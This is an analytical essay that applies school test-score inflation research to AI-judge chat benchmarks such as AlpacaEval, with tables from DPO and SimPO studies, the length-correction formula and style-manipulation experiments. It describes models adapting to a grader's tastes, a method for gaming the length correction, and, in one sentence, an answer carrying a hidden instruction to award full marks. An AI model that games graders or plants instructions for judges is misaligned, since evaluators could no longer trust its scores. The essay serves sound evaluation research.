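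Koretz and Béguin stop short of putting numbers on inference weights, since people rarely specify them fully. If we pretend to know them anyway, and express both kinds of weight on the same scale, the account fits on one line:

$$\text{inflation} = \Delta S - \Delta T \approx \sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta p_i$$

Here ΔS is the gain in the score, ΔT is the gain in the target, wᵢ is the inference weight of element i and Δpᵢ is the change in performance on it. A gain is inflated when it comes from elements that the test overweights. A loss on an underweighted element also adds to inflation, because it barely lowers the score.

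In this invented example, a class prepares for a test on percentages, and a parent wants to know how much the pupils' understanding has improved. Performance on each element runs from 0 to 100.

| Element | Test weight | Inference weight | Change in performance | Effect on score | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a percentage of an amount | 0.6 | 0.4 | +10 | +6 | +4 |
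| Finding a percentage change | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working back to the original price | 0 | 0.3 | −5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Recognizing the usual wording | 0.2 | 0 | +30 | +6 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | +12 | +2.5 |

The score rises by 12 points and understanding by 2.5, so inflation is 9.5 points. Familiar wording accounts for 6 of these. Another 2 come from the extra weight on finding a percentage of an amount, and the last 1.5 from original prices, where the pupils got worse but the test had no questions. The score can also understate improvement. If the class had improved by 10 points on all three kinds of problem and learned nothing about the wording, the score would have risen by only 8.

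The weights a test gives to different skills never exactly match their weights in the inference drawn from its scores, but tests work tolerably well when little depends on them. Pupils who are good at one kind of percentage problem tend to be good at the others, so a lopsided sample of problems still ranks them about right. Pressure to raise scores weakens the link between tested and untested skills, because teachers can then improve the tested ones without improving the rest. E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized testing, warned of this in 1951. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) draws on Koretz's work to make the related point that evidence of a test's accuracy from before anyone had a stake in it is not enough once people do.

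### Coaching, reallocation and cheating

Teachers under pressure may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, expects all three to produce real learning, at least up to a point. Coaching, reallocation and cheating can raise scores by more than pupils learn, each in a different way.

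Coaching is preparation aimed at incidental features of a test. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem, by which the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest, are one example. Question writers generally choose triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, which spares pupils awkward square roots. A preparation book for the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts therefore advised pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios" 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has memorized these and sees short sides of 6 and 8 can write 10 without squaring anything, but the ratios don't help when the short sides are 4 and 6.

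Suppose instead that a teacher drops the lessons on volume, which the test seldom covers, and spends the time on the theorem. The pupils now understand the theorem and deserve their marks on that question, but the total is misleading because parents read it as a measure of all the geometry in the course. Koretz calls this reallocation, and it is harmless or even useful if the neglected material matters little. Moving time from music to mathematics doesn't inflate the mathematics score either. A teacher might also cheat by pointing to the right answer during the test or correcting the sheet afterwards, and the mark then reflects nothing the pupil can do.

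An auditor can detect reallocation by asking about the untested topics, since the results for each tested topic are still sound. Coaching makes the result for the tested topic itself wrong, so the auditor has to ask about the same topic in an unfamiliar form. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. The Massachusetts book also taught that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the test often asked about it. This rule is real geometry, but Koretz and Béguin count drilling it as coaching unless that particular rule matters for the conclusion people draw from the scores.

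All of this works well only because the tests repeat similar questions from year to year instead of sampling the subject afresh. One of New York's eighth-grade mathematics standards required pupils to apply percentages to problems such as taxes, discounts, interest and tips. Over five years the state asked 12 questions on it, and 11 of them gave pupils an amount and a percentage to multiply, sometimes with the result then added to the amount or subtracted from it. A seventh-grade standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵ and 7.1 × 10⁴. Four of the five questions on it showed four such numbers and asked for the largest. A teacher can train a class to pick the biggest exponent and, if there is a tie, the biggest number in front, without explaining what either means.

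Testing agencies have reasons to repeat similar questions. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, parents and teachers protest at surprises, and similar questions make scores easier to compare from year to year. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test closely to the official curriculum does little to prevent inflation. New York's percentage questions all matched the standard.

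What a test omits can be predictable too. The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes a hypothetical test that covers three-quarters of a subject, and adds that the missing quarter would typically contain the more demanding thinking and the application of knowledge. Teachers who follow such a test closely will therefore tend to neglect the hardest material.

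### An AI judge's taste is part of the test

When an AI judge grades a chat model, the test includes the judge's preferences as well as the prompts. Each element of an answer has a test weight, including its accuracy, completeness, length, headings, bold type, tone and resemblance to the judge's own writing. The weight on length, for example, is how much the grade changes when an answer gets longer and nothing else about it changes. Researchers have estimated some of these weights by altering an answer's style while holding its quality fixed.

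The weight on accuracy probably varies most. A judge can penalize only the errors it detects, so accuracy may count heavily on an easy question about geography and very little on a hard one about tax law. Length and layout, by contrast, are visible in every answer. As in the National Academies' example, the elements that are hardest to assess may get the least weight.

An AI judge's preferences are also more predictable than the questions on a school test. Even if a benchmark replaced all its prompts every month, the same judge model would still apply the same preferences to the answers. New prompts prevent developers from preparing particular answers, but developers can still train a model to fit the judge's preferences.

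In schools, Koretz notes, predictable questions inflate scores only if teachers recognize the pattern and have an effective way to exploit it. For example, someone had to discover the popular Pythagorean ratios and print them in a book. With AI feedback, nobody has to recognize the pattern, because gradient-based training finds such regularities automatically if they appear in the preference data. If a confident tone was more common in the answers GPT-4 preferred, DPO would tend to push Zephyr towards it even if nobody at Hugging Face had noticed.

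Such a change of tone corresponds to coaching. An example of reallocation would be a developer training mostly on English technical questions like those in Arena-Hard, if the model got much better at them but worse at long conversations or at Portuguese. The gain on technical questions would be real, but it wouldn't justify claiming that the model is better at chat overall. An answer containing a hidden instruction to award full marks would be cheating.

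The warning about evidence gathered before the stakes also applies to AI judges. Suppose a judge agrees with people on most pairs of answers from models that nobody tuned on its preferences. Among those answers, the longer, more detailed ones may also be better, so a judge that overweights length still picks the right winner. Tuning can then make answers longer without making them better, and the old agreement rate no longer applies. Anyone who wants to trust the judge on tuned models has to measure its agreement with people on those models' answers.

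### Greater ability, better fit or adaptation to the grader

A tuned model may win more often because its ability has improved and it now gets more facts right, solves more problems or follows instructions it used to miss. It may instead present the same substance in a way that suits users better, for instance by putting the conclusion first. Or it may have adapted to the grader, which raises the judge's score without the improvement the score is meant to show. A single gain can combine all three, so it helps to ask how much each contributes.

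Whether a gain is inflated depends partly on what the score is meant to show. Koretz describes a hypothetical employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three had different official standards for mathematics, but the employer expects the same competence from every applicant. So a test's users may have a target that its makers never wrote down, and different users may have different targets. A second hypothetical example applies this to a chat model whose judge score has risen by 8 points.

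| Element | Change | Test weight | Weight if the claim is "more capable" | Weight if the claim is "users will prefer it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, relevant content | +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Length and layout that suit readers | +10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Features that only the judge rewards | +20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain | | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

Of the 8 points, 6 are inflation if the developer claims that the model has become more capable, but 2.8 are inflation if the developer claims only that users will prefer it. The answers and the judge are the same in both cases. When developers publish a win rate without saying what it is meant to measure, readers can assume the more flattering claim.

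### Longer answers that users also like

Gains from length are the hardest to classify as real or inflated. Suppose a model answers "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" in 60 words before tuning and 180 words after. The judge and most users prefer the longer answer, but their agreement may not be enough to show that the gain is real.

Whether the gain is inflated depends first on what the extra 120 words contain. If they explain that starch recrystallizes faster at fridge temperature, that freezing nearly stops the process and that toasting partly reverses it, the answer is better and the length is a by-product. If they repeat the first 60 words in a warmer tone and end with an offer of further help, users might still vote for the longer answer, especially if they skim, because a long answer looks thorough. Their votes are then good evidence that users will choose the model, but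 not that it explains more.

Even where users value length, the judge may reward it more. In the formula, length then has a positive inference weight and a larger test weight, and the excess is inflation. If 120 extra words are worth 2 points to users but add 5 to the judge's score, 3 of those 5 points are inflated. Measuring inflation therefore requires comparing how strongly users and the judge favor a trait, since both can favor it to different degrees.

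The weights can also change as the answers grow, because a test weight is a partial derivative and holds only near the current answer. Users may like it when answers grow from 60 words to 180 but dislike a further increase to 540. If the judge keeps rewarding length, training may make answers longer than the point where the judge and users agree. Early gains would then be mostly real and later ones mostly inflated, although both came from longer answers.

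A fair rule is to credit length as far as informed users value it for the purpose at hand and to count only the rest as inflation. Treating all length as bias would be a mistake, because comparing only answers of equal length removes the explanation of the starch along with the padding. To apply the rule, we need evidence from a source other than the original judge.

### What each explanation predicts

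Four checks can help explain a gain. A held-out judge supplied no training signal and is unrelated to the model that did. Length-matched comparisons pair answers of about the same number of words. Checkable answers, such as the result of a calculation, can be marked right or wrong without relying on a judge's taste. In blind human ratings, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives the result to expect if a single explanation accounted for the whole gain.

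| Explanation | Held-out judge | Length-matched answers | Checkable answers | Blind human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | gain remains | gain mostly remains, but shrinks if the new ability appears as extra detail | more are correct | people prefer the tuned model, most clearly when they can check the facts |
| Better fit to users | gain remains if this judge shares users' taste | gain shrinks if users wanted longer answers, otherwise remains | little change | people prefer the tuned model |
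| Adaptation to the grader | gain shrinks, unless this judge shares the first judge's bias | gain shrinks if the bias concerns length, otherwise remains | no change or fewer correct | little or no preference for the tuned model |

No single check separates all three explanations. A developer can use questions with checkable answers to distinguish greater ability from the other two, and blind human ratings to distinguish a better fit from adaptation to the grader. If the judge's score rises but the number of correct answers stays the same, a better fit is the likely explanation when people prefer the new answers, and adaptation is more likely when they have no preference.

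Length matching is the least conclusive, since a gain that shrinks is consistent with all three explanations. The held-out judge is more useful, but it can miss inflation because language models from different companies may share a preference for long, tidy answers. Similarly, in the 1991 school district, the parallel form of the live test showed little sign of inflation, but the test with different question formats revealed it. An audit can reveal inflation only if it differs from the original test in the feature that caused the inflation. So a gain that disappears under a held-out judge is stronger evidence of inflation than a gain that survives is of real improvement.

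Tests with checkable answers mostly cover mathematics, coding and factual questions, so a model that has become better at writing travel blogs may show no gain on them. A flat result rules out greater ability only for the kinds of task the tests cover.

### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

Most school questions have a fixed answer, so a coached pupil who writes 10 for the longest side is right even if they understand little geometry. AlpacaEval gives its judge no answer key, so a model can score higher without getting any more answers right. The style of a school question also has nothing to do with geometry, whereas layout may be part of what makes a chat answer good, so the table needs a separate entry for a better fit to users.

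The comparison works best for school tests that people mark by a rubric, a written guide to what earns points. Kentucky's test in the 1990s consisted mainly of written answers and practical tasks, and its gains were still badly inflated, so inflation does not require multiple-choice questions. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on how rubrics shape lessons: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Outsiders can read and criticize a rubric. An AI judge may receive written criteria too, but much of what it rewards is implicit in its parameters, so researchers have to infer it from the judge's choices.

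Classrooms and chat benchmarks also differ in who has a stake in the scores. Ho and Polikoff begin their analysis of school accountability by asking who holds whom accountable. With chat benchmarks, customers, investors and other researchers hold developers accountable, and the model gains nothing from a high score. The developer is in the teacher's position, but unlike a teacher, a developer can train ten versions of a model and publish the one with the highest score. Zephyr's makers did this on a smaller scale when they chose their training settings by MT-Bench results. If ten versions are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. This kind of inflation does not depend on the judge's preferences, and fresh prompts under the same judge would be enough to expose it.

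Effort, much disputed in the school audits, is a smaller problem here. The DPO loss doesn't reward a model for holding back on an unfamiliar benchmark, so low effort is an unlikely explanation when a tuned model does worse on the audit than on the original. Poor test conditions are a more likely one. If the auditor formats the conversation differently from the training format or cuts answers off too early, the score will drop for reasons unrelated to inflation. Unlike a child's motivation, the auditor can control these settings and use the same ones before and after tuning.

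A developer who keeps a copy of the model from before preference tuning can also run both versions on an audit invented years later. The researchers in the 1991 district, by contrast, could not go back and give their alternate test to the third-graders of 1986.

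## What published leaderboards show about small tuned models

Developers often publish a model's scores from before and after preference tuning, and some include both a chat benchmark and a test with fixed answers. These tables are the closest equivalent in AI to comparing a state's gains on its own test with its gains on the national NAEP test, except that the chat benchmark and the fixed-answer test seldom measure the same ability.

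### Zephyr against a model ten times its size

The table compares Zephyr with two other 7-billion-parameter chat models and with Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta had tuned on human feedback. GPT-4 judged the answers on the first two benchmarks. The other four are multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers school and professional knowledge, ARC covers science, HellaSwag involves choosing the likely continuation of a scene, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions.

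| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.60 | 61.44 | 62.03 | 84.52 | 57.44 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 6.84 | – | 55.38 | 54.52 | 75.63 | 56.28 |
| Xwin-LM 7B | 6.19 | 87.83 | 49.98 | 56.57 | 79.40 | 47.89 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.66 | 69.83 | 67.32 | 87.33 | 44.92 |

Zephyr beat Llama-2-Chat by half a point on MT-Bench but trailed it by more than 8 points on MMLU. This is weak evidence of inflation, because Llama-2-Chat has ten times as many parameters and can store more facts, and following instructions well is a different skill. The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmark. Llama-2-Chat was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, though within the margin of error, and Zephyr was far ahead on TruthfulQA.

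Zephyr also outscored the other 7B models on all four academic tests, and Tunstall and colleagues credit DPO for this. But those models had different makers and training data. Comparing Zephyr before and after DPO would show whether DPO was responsible, and Tunstall and colleagues report that comparison only for the chat benchmarks.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) followed Zephyr's recipe, training Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then applying DPO with UltraFeedback, and tested the model after each stage. DPO raised ARC from 58.3 to 61.3, HellaSwag from 80.8 to 83.6 and TruthfulQA from 40.4 to 53.1, but lowered MMLU from 60.1 to 58.5. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 28.1 to 21.8 percent. DPO therefore probably deserves some credit for Zephyr's academic scores, but Zephyr's makers had left out mathematics, where the score fell most.

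"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" reports that Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models in MT-Bench's mathematics and coding categories. One example, which the paper says was chosen to show DPO in a good light, asks about a startup that invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much each following year. Before DPO, the model said the third year's investment would be $8,000. After DPO, it correctly said $2,000 but added an unrequested three-year total of $12,000, which should have been $14,000. The longer answer is better, but a judge might miss the new mistake.

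### What one pass of DPO added

To find out which stages of training mattered, Tunstall and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B in four ways.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 (1.63) |
| Supervised tuning only | 6.64 | 85.65 (1.23) |
| Supervised tuning, then more of it on GPT-4's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 (1.44) |
| Supervised tuning, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 (1.22) |

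According to the paper, adding DPO to supervised tuning gave "a large increase in both benchmarks". On AlpacaEval the increase was 0.42 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7, four times the difference. The errors are probably correlated because both models answered the same prompts, but the correlation would have to be nearly perfect for 0.42 to be distinguishable from chance. The MT-Bench gain of 0.36 has no standard error, although Meng and colleagues found a larger gain, from 6.3 to 7.3, when they repeated the recipe with GPT-4 as judge.

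The third row also conflicts with the paper's claim that the extra supervised tuning made no difference. The AlpacaEval score dropped by 7 points, well outside the error. Training the model to imitate the answers GPT-4 had rated highest therefore lowered the scores GPT-4 gave it.

After three passes of DPO, the released Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60 on AlpacaEval. Preference tuning raised both scores above those from supervised tuning alone, with a gain of 5 points on AlpacaEval, or about three standard errors.

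The team was surprised that these later passes helped at all. After the first pass, the model already ranked every training pair in GPT-4's order, which usually means that a model has begun to memorize its training data. Further training should then make it worse on new prompts, but the chat scores went up. The DPO loss may be part of the explanation. A pair counts as correctly ranked once the change in log-probability is greater for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, but the loss keeps falling as that gap widens, so training continues to widen it. It is unclear whether this moved the model towards better answers or towards GPT-4's tastes, since GPT-4 also judged the results.

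### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

One of those tastes is for long answers. The question behind AlpacaEval's length correction is what the win rate would have been if the tested model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

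Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, x is the instruction, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the DPO loss.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, which is the same for every instruction. The length term takes the difference between the two answers' lengths, ℓ_m − ℓ_b, and divides it by its standard deviation s. The tanh function then flattens large differences. An answer one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76 and an answer two standard deviations longer counts as 0.96, so further length adds almost nothing. The coefficient φ_m measures how much length helped the tested model. In the instruction term, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients set how much that difficulty helps or hurts each model.

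The difficulties γ_x come from a first regression on all the models together. The other coefficients come from a separate regression for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores.

The corrected win rate leaves out the length term and averages what remains over all 805 instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

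Suppose that for one instruction the model term is −0.6, the instruction term is 0.2 and φ_m is 0.8, and that the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the three terms add up to 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55 percent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the predicted chance is 40 percent.

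To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives the results for three of them, with the raw win rate followed by the corrected one in each cell.

| Model | Asked to be concise | No request | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
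| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge and the baseline. After the correction, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

The correction achieved less for Alpaca-7B, the only small model in the test. Its detailed answers scored about one and a half times as high as its concise ones both before and after the correction. These win rates are low enough for rounding and chance to affect the ratio, so they do not show whether the method works for small models.

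### Which models lost and gained places

The correction changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. A model from the company Snorkel, built on Mistral 7B and tuned with DPO, fell eight places as its win rate against the baseline dropped from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained twenty places as its win rate against the same baseline rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. Snorkel's answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline and 1,140 for GPT-4.

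The Snorkel entry was also a "best-of-16" system, which generates sixteen answers to each prompt and submits the one that a scoring model rates highest. Its score therefore measures the tuned model and this selection step together, but a user who runs the model normally gets only one answer.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length lowered scores most for open models with preference tuning. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers, since their developers could use AlpacaEval as a target. That is plausible, but tuning on preferences from any grader that favours long answers could have had the same effect, even if nobody was targeting the benchmark. Snorkel's preferences, for example, came from PairRM, a small scoring model. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of human voters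 on Chatbot Arena.

Correcting win rates for length can change conclusions about methods as well as models. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyPO, a version of DPO that ignores the reference model on pairs where it favours the rejected answer. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO had a raw win rate of 47.9 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for Meng and colleagues' SimPO. The length correction lowered these to 38.9 and 38.4 percent, removing nearly all of HyPO's lead. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO still led by about 3 points after the correction.

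### When every answer is long

A developer could game the correction itself by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leaving its good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the altered answers scored 3.7 percent without the correction and 25.9 percent with it. They added a penalty that keeps φ_m small unless the data strongly support a large value, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2 percent.

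D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raise a different objection that applies to honest entries too: the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how the judge treats its shorter answers, so the corrected score is an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

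The formula shows that the correction is likely to be too weak for models that are always verbose. If a model's answers are always about two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the length term and the model term are both nearly constant across instructions, so the regression cannot separate their effects. The penalty, which guards against cut-off answers, favors a small φ_m and a larger model term, so the corrected score keeps much of what the judge gave for length.

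D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their own results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its corrected AlpacaEval score rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, its best checkpoint gained 2.5 points on one version and 5.1 on another. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so the score could also have been raised by preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on data it generated.

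### Chat win rates beside school arithmetic

Even a perfect length correction would leave the other habits a judge may reward, so it helps to see what happened to answers that need no judge. Meng and colleagues report both kinds of result for four starting models. Their method, SimPO, drops DPO's reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward for an answer,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

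where |y| is the number of tokens, and it trains the preferred answer to lead by a set margin. Two of the starting models had only supervised tuning on UltraChat and then learned from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The other two were finished chat models. Each wrote five answers to every prompt, and PairRM picked the best and the worst as a training pair.

Each cell in the table gives the score before preference tuning, after DPO and after SimPO. The AlpacaEval figures include the length correction.

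| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised tuning only | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 58.5 / 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 | 60.4 / 60.5 / 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised tuning only | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 | 64.9 / 64.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 | 67.1 / 66.9 / 65.6 |

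The study covers nine tuning methods, in 36 combinations of method and starting model. The corrected AlpacaEval score rose in all 36, while accuracy on GSM8K fell in 29. In six of the seven combinations where GSM8K accuracy did not fall, the method's loss also included a supervised-tuning term, which keeps raising the probability of good example answers.

Meng and colleagues suggest several causes, including the training data, the settings and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. Another possible cause is that preference tuning can make even the preferred answer less likely. This would be especially damaging in mathematics, where changing a single token can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

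The chat gain can be real even though arithmetic scores fell. The same models mostly improved on TruthfulQA, some by more than 10 points, and a user who wants help with a letter may well be better off. But the results contradict the claim that the tuned model is more capable in general, which a reader might easily infer from a nearly doubled win rate.

### How hard to train

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama-3 models, users complained that the models had gotten worse at specific tasks. The team then retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

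| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The first 18.6-point gain in win rate came with a 1.5-point drop in mathematics, while the last 9.1-point gain came with drops of almost 20 points in mathematics and 7 on MMLU. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would choose the version in the bottom row, which is the one the team released.

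These tests used no worked examples. In another set of tests, with five examples before each question, the same released version lost 13 points on GSM8K instead of 21, and half a point on MMLU instead of 7. Two reports could therefore use the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions about whether tuning had harmed its knowledge.

SimPO raised the corrected AlpacaEval score of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 51.1 to 72.4 percent, while its scores on GSM8K (87.4 to 88.0) and MMLU (72.7 to 72.2) barely changed. The learning rate made little difference. The SimPO team then submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, where it rose from 36th to 25th place in the human voting, so the gain was at least partly real for users. The size of the gain is less certain, because the tuned model scored well above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval (55.0 percent), which is hard to reconcile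 with 25th place in the human voting.

### Choosing a method by its win rate

Models trained with a supervised loss term tended to keep their math ability, so Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preferences from ArmoRM, a stronger scoring model, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7 to 64.1 percent, close to the original model's 68.7. The corrected AlpacaEval score fell from 53.7 to 41.4.

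Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, then tested the ingredients of more than ten variants of DPO, judging each by its effect on the AlpacaEval score. The supervised term lowered the score by 4.4 points, so they dropped it, and they left tests of reasoning to future work. Their final recipe raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.9 to 51.7 percent. The recipe may be excellent, but it omits the one ingredient that had protected mathematics in the earlier study, and the results would not have shown any resulting loss in mathematics. This looks like what is called reallocation in school testing, although the researchers simply followed the score.

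Zhao and colleagues also used a second judge, Llama-3-70B. After length correction, their recipe scored 9.8 points higher than plain DPO when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 6.2 points higher when Llama-3-70B was. It is encouraging that most of the gain remained, but Llama-3-70B is not a held-out judge, because ArmoRM, which supplied the preferences, was built on Llama-3-8B.

Benchmarks with known answers can also rank training methods differently from benchmarks scored by a judge model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared training on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of the model's own answers with training on pairs in which it lightly revised one of them. In the best results for each method, choosing produced the larger gain on AlpacaEval (7.6 points against 5.1), while revising produced the larger gain on MixEval-Hard (7.7 against 4.7). The MixEval-Hard figures overstate the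 typical gain because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints. Averaged over all 18, the gain from revising was 2.9 points.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers often include a test with fixed answers, but they compare their results with different baselines. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO keeps or improves performance on GSM8K and five other tests relative to DPO and SimPO. In the earlier study, DPO and SimPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score by about 18 points, so a new method can match them and still leave the model much worse at mathematics than before tuning. The HyPO paper's main tables of chat results also leave out the untuned models, so readers cannot tell from them how much tuning added.

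*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which covers models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters, has a more informative layout. One table gives each method's win rate at the settings where its academic accuracy peaked, and another gives its accuracy at the settings where its win rate peaked. If those settings are far apart, the developer has to choose between peak accuracy and peak win rate. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports GSM8K and a harder mathematics test alongside all three chat benchmarks.

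Tuning can also weaken a model's mathematics when it leaves the original parameters unchanged. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), researchers trained a small add-on to adjust the internal features of Gemma-2 models. It fitted the preference data better than full tuning did and scored higher on TruthfulQA, but mathematical reasoning collapsed.

Papers still differ in whether they correct win rates for length. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) gives raw and corrected win rates for Mistral-7B, and the correction lowers the score of its most verbose version the most, by 4.6 points. The study also filters its training data with Qwen3-8B and evaluates with two models from other companies. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each tuned model directly with its own untuned version, which is the right comparison for measuring what tuning added. But it reports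 only raw win rates and relies on telling the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. The instruction may help, but readers cannot tell from raw win rates whether the judge followed it.

### What else differed

Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat differ in size, base model, training data and whose preferences they learned. Any of these differences could explain why one did better on MT-Bench and the other on MMLU. Nobody assigned these traits at random, and developers choose which models to submit and which scores to publish. Even if a GPT-4 judge didn't favor GPT-4-tuned models, they could do well on a leaderboard because capable teams chose GPT-4's feedback as the best available.

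Comparisons within one paper hold more constant than comparisons between papers, where small differences between labs still affect scores. Yuan et al. and Meng et al. both tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on the same two datasets and used the same judge, but their corrected AlpacaEval scores were 22.6 and 15.1 percent. This 7.5-point gap is larger than the gap between DPO and SimPO in either paper.

The learning-rate series comes closest to an experiment, because the team changed only one setting and kept the model and method the same. Unless chance differences between runs were very large, the higher rate caused the loss in mathematics. But the series does not show why the win rate rose 9 points, which could be due to better content, clearer layout or something else the graders like. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different judges' preferences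 and then have every judge grade every copy.

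## Experiments that change an answer's style and hold its quality fixed

An experimenter can compare two versions of the same answer, rather than two whole models, by changing a single feature and having the judge choose between them. If the two versions are equally good, a neutral judge should pick each about half the time. Having people choose as well shows whether users share the judge's preference.

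It is hard to change an answer's style without changing anything else. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that well-known paired tests of demographic bias tacitly assume that any difference in the result comes from the attribute the experimenter changed. That assumption can fail in style experiments, because a language model that lengthens an answer may also smooth the prose, correct a mistake or add a fact.

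### Flattery, padding and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the side effects of rewriting by rewriting each answer twice. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add more of one feature, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects should be present in both.

The experiments varied five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and praising them) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For a question about the benefits of exercise, the sycophantic answer tells the user they are absolutely right to ask, and the answer with jargon cites "hemodynamic homeostasis" as a benefit.

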